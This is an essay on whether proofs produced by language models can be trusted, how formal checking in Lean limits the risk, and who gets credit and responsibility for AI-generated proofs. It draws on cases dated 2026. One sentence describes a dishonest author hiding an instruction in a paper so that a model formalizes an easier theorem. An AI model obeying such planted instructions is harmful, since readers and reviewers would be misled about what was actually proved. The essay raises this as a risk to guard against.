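Tanswell and Berg's first argument comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke defined a function called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition until the total passes some enormous number and different answers after that. Every sum anyone has ever done fits both, so a model that had learned quus would have passed every test so far. The same could be true of any other concept or rule of inference. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5.

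People also learn from a limited number of examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows how rarely they diverge, while language models are already known to behave oddly. Trust in a model is therefore only probabilistic. Tanswell and Berg compare this trust to the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random trials to check whether a number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes a single trial at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 is below one in a trillion, but mathematicians still don't count a successful run as a proof.

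This is a good argument against accepting a model's bare claim, but it is much weaker against a written proof. If line 1,389 contains "2 + 2 = 5", a reader can see the mistake and a proof assistant will reject it. Tanswell and Berg more or less grant this, but argue that people are too bad at checking proofs for this to help.

They borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person who directs a machine and draws on its strength. In a reverse centaur, the machine takes the lead and the person watches for errors, which people do badly, especially when errors are rare. Mathematicians often read a proof by looking at its overall idea and asking whether the methods suit the problem. But a language model can make a mistake in a routine passage that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent style makes the mistake hard to spot. Checking may become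 harder as the models improve, because readers will be less careful.

Tanswell and Berg admit that their claim about how people spot errors is empirical and too general to test directly. If it is right, it favors Riehl over Pantsar, since programs don't have lapses of attention. Tanswell and Berg reply that autoformalization only moves the problem to the translation, because a language model must translate the prose before a proof assistant can check it. An "invalid" verdict may only mean that the model translated badly, and a "valid" one may mean that it made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in the paper telling the model to formalize an easier theorem. Someone could check the translation by hand, but that would make them a reverse centaur again.

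### If people write the formal statement

The translation problem is much smaller if a person writes the theorem in the formal language and the machine supplies only the proof. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer in favor of this arrangement, but most of their objections concern a machine that translates everything. With a human-written statement, the machine can't swap the theorem for an easier one, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof against that statement. A deviant concept can only lead to steps that the kernel rejects. A failed attempt does no harm either, since it leaves open whether the theorem is true.

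Even if a proof passes Lean's check, the person may have written the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody will be able to prove the statement. It would be worse to make the theorem too easy, for instance by covering only exponents that are multiples of 4, a case that Fermat could already prove.

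In the thread that Buzzard joined, Kim Morrison suggested making such slips easier to find by putting the theorem's statement in a separate file that uses only definitions from Mathlib, so that a reviewer would only have to read that file. Morrison was responding to Eric Vergo, a former engineer who had spent about 100 hours getting Claude to write more than 3,000 lines of Lean. Lean accepted the code, but Vergo didn't know whether the theorem in it was the one he intended.

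Morrison's method depends on Mathlib having the right definitions. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that formal theorem means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Tanswell and Berg could fairly call that a probabilistic reason to trust them.

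The remaining translation worry therefore varies by theorem. It concerns a few lines for Fermat's Last Theorem and thousands for the classification. Machines that write definitions in bulk could make it worse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

The kernel is also open to doubt, because Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee of correctness. People can reduce this risk by running a proof through other checkers. Tanswell and Berg would still say that the proof lacks properly mathematical justification if nobody can take it in as a whole. But that objection applies equally to the formal proof of the four-color theorem, which people wrote, so it isn't specific to language models.

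### Evidence from late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction from it that the other two used. This shows how one mistake can spread when a model builds on its own results. The three withdrawals are weak evidence about the overall error rate, because nobody could have checked the other manuscripts in a day.

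About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it could easily be misled, much as Tanswell and Berg feared. A reader can avoid this by reading the formal statement, which is far less work than reading the proof.

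The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had a more thorough check. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture states that if the polynomial's values vary enough, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed polynomial in d, however many variables there are. It follows that on most inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls writing in 2019 about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

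Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced the result on 6 November, with a complete formalization in Lean. The next day, four researchers at MIT and Stanford released an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They arrange the argument in four main steps, relate each to earlier work, and accept weaker numerical bounds than the original to bring out the main ideas.

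This is close to what Pantsar hoped for. Lean confirmed that the steps of the proof follow, and the experts worked out its ideas, without anyone needing to know how the model had found it. This also comes close to Riehl's standard, although the exposition was not a journal referee's report. The experts used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, so the reading was not purely human, but Pantsar had allowed for this when he wrote of scrutiny by peers "whether human or artificial".

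Few proofs will get this much attention, and some are far too long to read in full. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge says he got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about functions closely tied to the prime numbers. The Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to check the code, and Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Mathematicians have to rely on the kernel for the correctness of proofs this long, and they can understand the argument only if somebody writes a readable version.

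## Who is the author of an AI-generated proof?

A mathematician who publishes a proof gets the credit if it is right and is responsible for any errors. If a machine found the proof, the credit and the responsibility may belong to different parties. Pantsar raised this problem at the end of his 2024 article, mostly as questions. He gave firmer answers ten months later in his preprint on research ethics.

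### The article's open questions

Pantsar expects that AI systems able to prove theorems and write papers would appear as co-authors and even sole authors. He leaves open whether a journal could list such a system as an author. One version of his community approach allows referees to assess a machine's paper without knowing its origin, in which case artificial agents would belong to the mathematical community.

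Pantsar worries that people will take credit for proofs that machines made, and he compares this to chess, where similar problems arose once programs outplayed people. Mathematicians also compete for jobs, so hidden use of AI would be unfair. The comparison works for careers but not for theorems, because secret help makes a chess win useless as evidence of the player's skill but doesn't invalidate a proof. A hiring committee therefore has more reason than a referee to ask who found a proof.

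Pantsar's other worry is accountability. He draws on the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach, who argues that an AI system is always part of a wider network of designers, administrators, legislators, marketers and users, and that trusting the system requires good reasons to trust those people and institutions. Pantsar admits that this may seem more relevant to medicine than to mathematics, but points out that technology depends on theorems too.

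This fits awkwardly with his view that mathematicians can judge a proof by reading it. But checking the steps doesn't show whether the authors have described the machine's role honestly or cited the work it drew on, so readers do have to trust people about those things.

### A human author and a label in the title

In the preprint, Pantsar adapts six guidelines that David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini wrote for the use of AI in science. Under one of them, AI systems cannot be authors, but researchers should describe what the systems contributed. Pantsar agrees, and wants a human author to answer for every published result and explain it when necessary, even if a machine did almost everything. He argued for such rules again in *The need for ethical guidelines in mathematical research*, a 2025 workshop abstract.

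The requirement puts a person's name on a proof that a machine made, which is close to what worried Pantsar in the article. To remedy this, he tries to make the machine's part obvious by dividing the use of AI into four types and proposing wording for the paper's title.

| What the AI does | Words in the title |
|---|---|
| Fills in routine parts of a proof | "an AI-assisted proof" if the use is extensive, otherwise none |
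| Finds a new proof of a known theorem | "an AI-generated proof" |
| Proves an existing conjecture | "an AI-generated proof" |
| Finds and proves a theorem that nobody had conjectured | "an AI-generated theorem and proof" |

Authorship now means responsibility, and the title shows where the proof came from. The article had allowed referees to review a proof without knowing that an AI was involved, but they can't do so if the title includes "an AI-generated proof". A journal could hide the label until the referees had reported, which would protect machine proofs from prejudice. But if Tanswell and Berg are right about language models' slips in routine passages, referees should know when to read those passages more carefully. The preprint's position seems better as long as machines and people make different kinds of mistakes.

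Labels also depend on authors' honesty. Pantsar cites a detector for AI-written text that OpenAI released in January 2023, which caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 papers, the detector would flag 26 of those and 81 of the other 900, so about three quarters of the flagged papers would be human-written. Even a perfect detector of AI prose would miss a machine's proof that a person had rewritten in their own words.

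### What mathematicians adopted

The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of journal rules updated in November 2025, matches Pantsar's later view on authorship. Under these rules, generative AI can't be an author because it can't be accountable for the work, and the named authors take full responsibility. They must declare any use of AI, including for ideas, language, and constructing or verifying proofs. Pantsar had criticized another publisher's guidelines for omitting tools that check mathematical content, and this declaration requirement covers them as he wanted.

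Authors can put the declaration at the relevant point in the paper or in the acknowledgements, where a reader skimming titles won't see it. The society does not ask for a label in the title. It also forbids referees to use AI for the review itself and treats uploading a manuscript to an AI tool as misconduct. Pantsar's article, by contrast, had allowed for artificial peers among the checkers.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) has wider support but cannot be enforced. It came out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues published it on 2 June 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It recommends that each paper include a separate section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. It also says that disclosure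 should help referees, which is a reason not to hide it from them.

The declaration is stricter than Pantsar about credit. It states that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". The London society's reason for excluding AI authors concerns only responsibility, and Pantsar's labels openly credit the machine with the proof. The Leiden group argues that AI can obscure the human labor behind a result but can't replace it. This is a fair warning about models trained on other people's papers, but it doesn't explain who should get credit when no living mathematician had the decisive idea.

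### An algorithm that two professors wrote up

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had brought only logarithmic improvements. Researchers assumed that nothing much faster exists and used that assumption to build a theory of which other problems are hard. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the assumption with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They also refuted a similar assumption about finding shortest paths in a network. For a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, so the result matters for theory rather than for practical computing.

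Claude found the underlying algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. In September 2026, Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two professors under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of the model's steps with known results, and worked out further consequences.

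Alman and Vassilevska Williams accept full responsibility for errors here, and they are well placed to do so because they had tried similar approaches without success. An internal Anthropic model later checked the main theorems in Lean, but not the versions for arbitrary real numbers, so those depend more on the two authors.

Credit is less settled. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write in their abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms as "found by Anthropic". *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) attributes the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams. Within weeks, specialists had variously credited the model, the company and the two people who wrote the paper. Nobody was hiding the model's role, but mathematicians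 normally cite a result by the names on the paper, so a model that can't be an author easily drops out of the record. Pantsar feared that people would take credit for machine proofs, but they can also be given credit they didn't seek.

His rules would require a label that the paper's title lacks, but it is hard to say which one. The result overturns an existing conjecture, which suggests "an AI-generated proof", but the published proof is partly the professors' work. The theorem about matrices behind the result seems to belong to the fourth type. "An AI-assisted proof" would be too weak, because Pantsar reserves that label for routine parts. His types classify what the machine did and don't account for what people did to the proof afterwards.

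*Preprocessed 3SUM* (2026), a paper on a related problem, reports that ChatGPT suggested the general approach to one step and that the full algorithm was developed without AI. This case is awkward for a different reason, which is that an idea is neither a routine part of a proof nor a whole proof. A few sentences of disclosure at the end of the paper describe ChatGPT's contribution better than any of the proposed titles could.

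### A paper under Claude's name

A linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space always has an eigenvector, a direction that it only rescales. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, which the transformation sends into itself. Such subspaces let mathematicians break a transformation into simpler pieces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, ordinary geometry with infinitely many dimensions) has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper under Claude's name with a counterexample, so the answer is no.

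*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof separately and ran it through three independent kernels. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class. A logical error is therefore unlikely, though journal review was still pending.

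But an author still has duties once the proof is correct. Readers may have questions or find a missing reference, and because they have no access to an internal model, in practice they have to go to the company. Anthropic had already posted another paper by Claude, on the Riemann zeta function, and updated it on 13 August 2026 after Claude revised it for clarity. A model can evidently rewrite its own paper, but the company controls what appears on its website. Von Eschenbach's argument applies well here, since readers rely on Anthropic to respond to criticism and keep the published record accurate.

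Under Pantsar's article, Claude could have been the sole author. Under his preprint, the paper would need a human author and, because the problem was already well known, the words "an AI-generated proof" in its title. The London society's journals could not publish the paper with Claude as its author, and the Leiden group would object to giving Claude the credit as well as the responsibility. The simplest way to satisfy Pantsar would be for the researchers who confirmed the argument to sign as responsible for it and state that Claude found it.

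Such a statement would matter more than the byline. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a different result to a mathematician at the company, with Claude as the tool that helped. Perhaps that mathematician contributed much more than anyone did to the invariant subspace proof. Readers can't tell from the choice of name alone, whereas Alman and Vassilevska Williams's account of their methods lets them judge.

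### The Yang–Mills proof and the people before it

In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

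This is nearly the reverse of Pantsar's worry about people claiming a machine's work, because here a machine's proof overshadowed work by people. His title label, "An AI-generated proof", would be accurate, but it wouldn't help and could strengthen the impression that the machine had done everything. His demand for a human author is more useful, because it gives the committee someone to complain to. The committee can't be that author itself, any more than a referee becomes responsible for a paper by recommending it.

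The London Mathematical Society requires authors to cite any work on which an AI tool's output depends. Under the Leiden Declaration, human authors alone are responsible for complete and accurate citations, and they should make an extra effort because AI tools attribute ideas poorly. If they can't trace a source satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Proof assistants don't help with attribution, since a proof can be valid without any references.

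Alman and Vassilevska Williams make such an effort when they trace Claude's algorithm to an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and a method that Don Coppersmith built on it in 1982. They also credit the many researchers who had shown how to turn a fast algorithm for one problem into fast algorithms for others. Seeing how much of the result was old required knowledge of the field.

Some debts, such as a debt to a rumor, are harder to cite. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first of them started. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that it began the effort after hearing a rumor, which it later connected to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Even without containing any proof, a rumor can help a company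 decide which problem is worth a very large amount of computing. Willison calculates that the agents' output on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at the public prices of another OpenAI model. Pantsar wanted disclosure partly to keep competition between mathematicians fair, but disclosure doesn't help those who can't afford computing on this scale.
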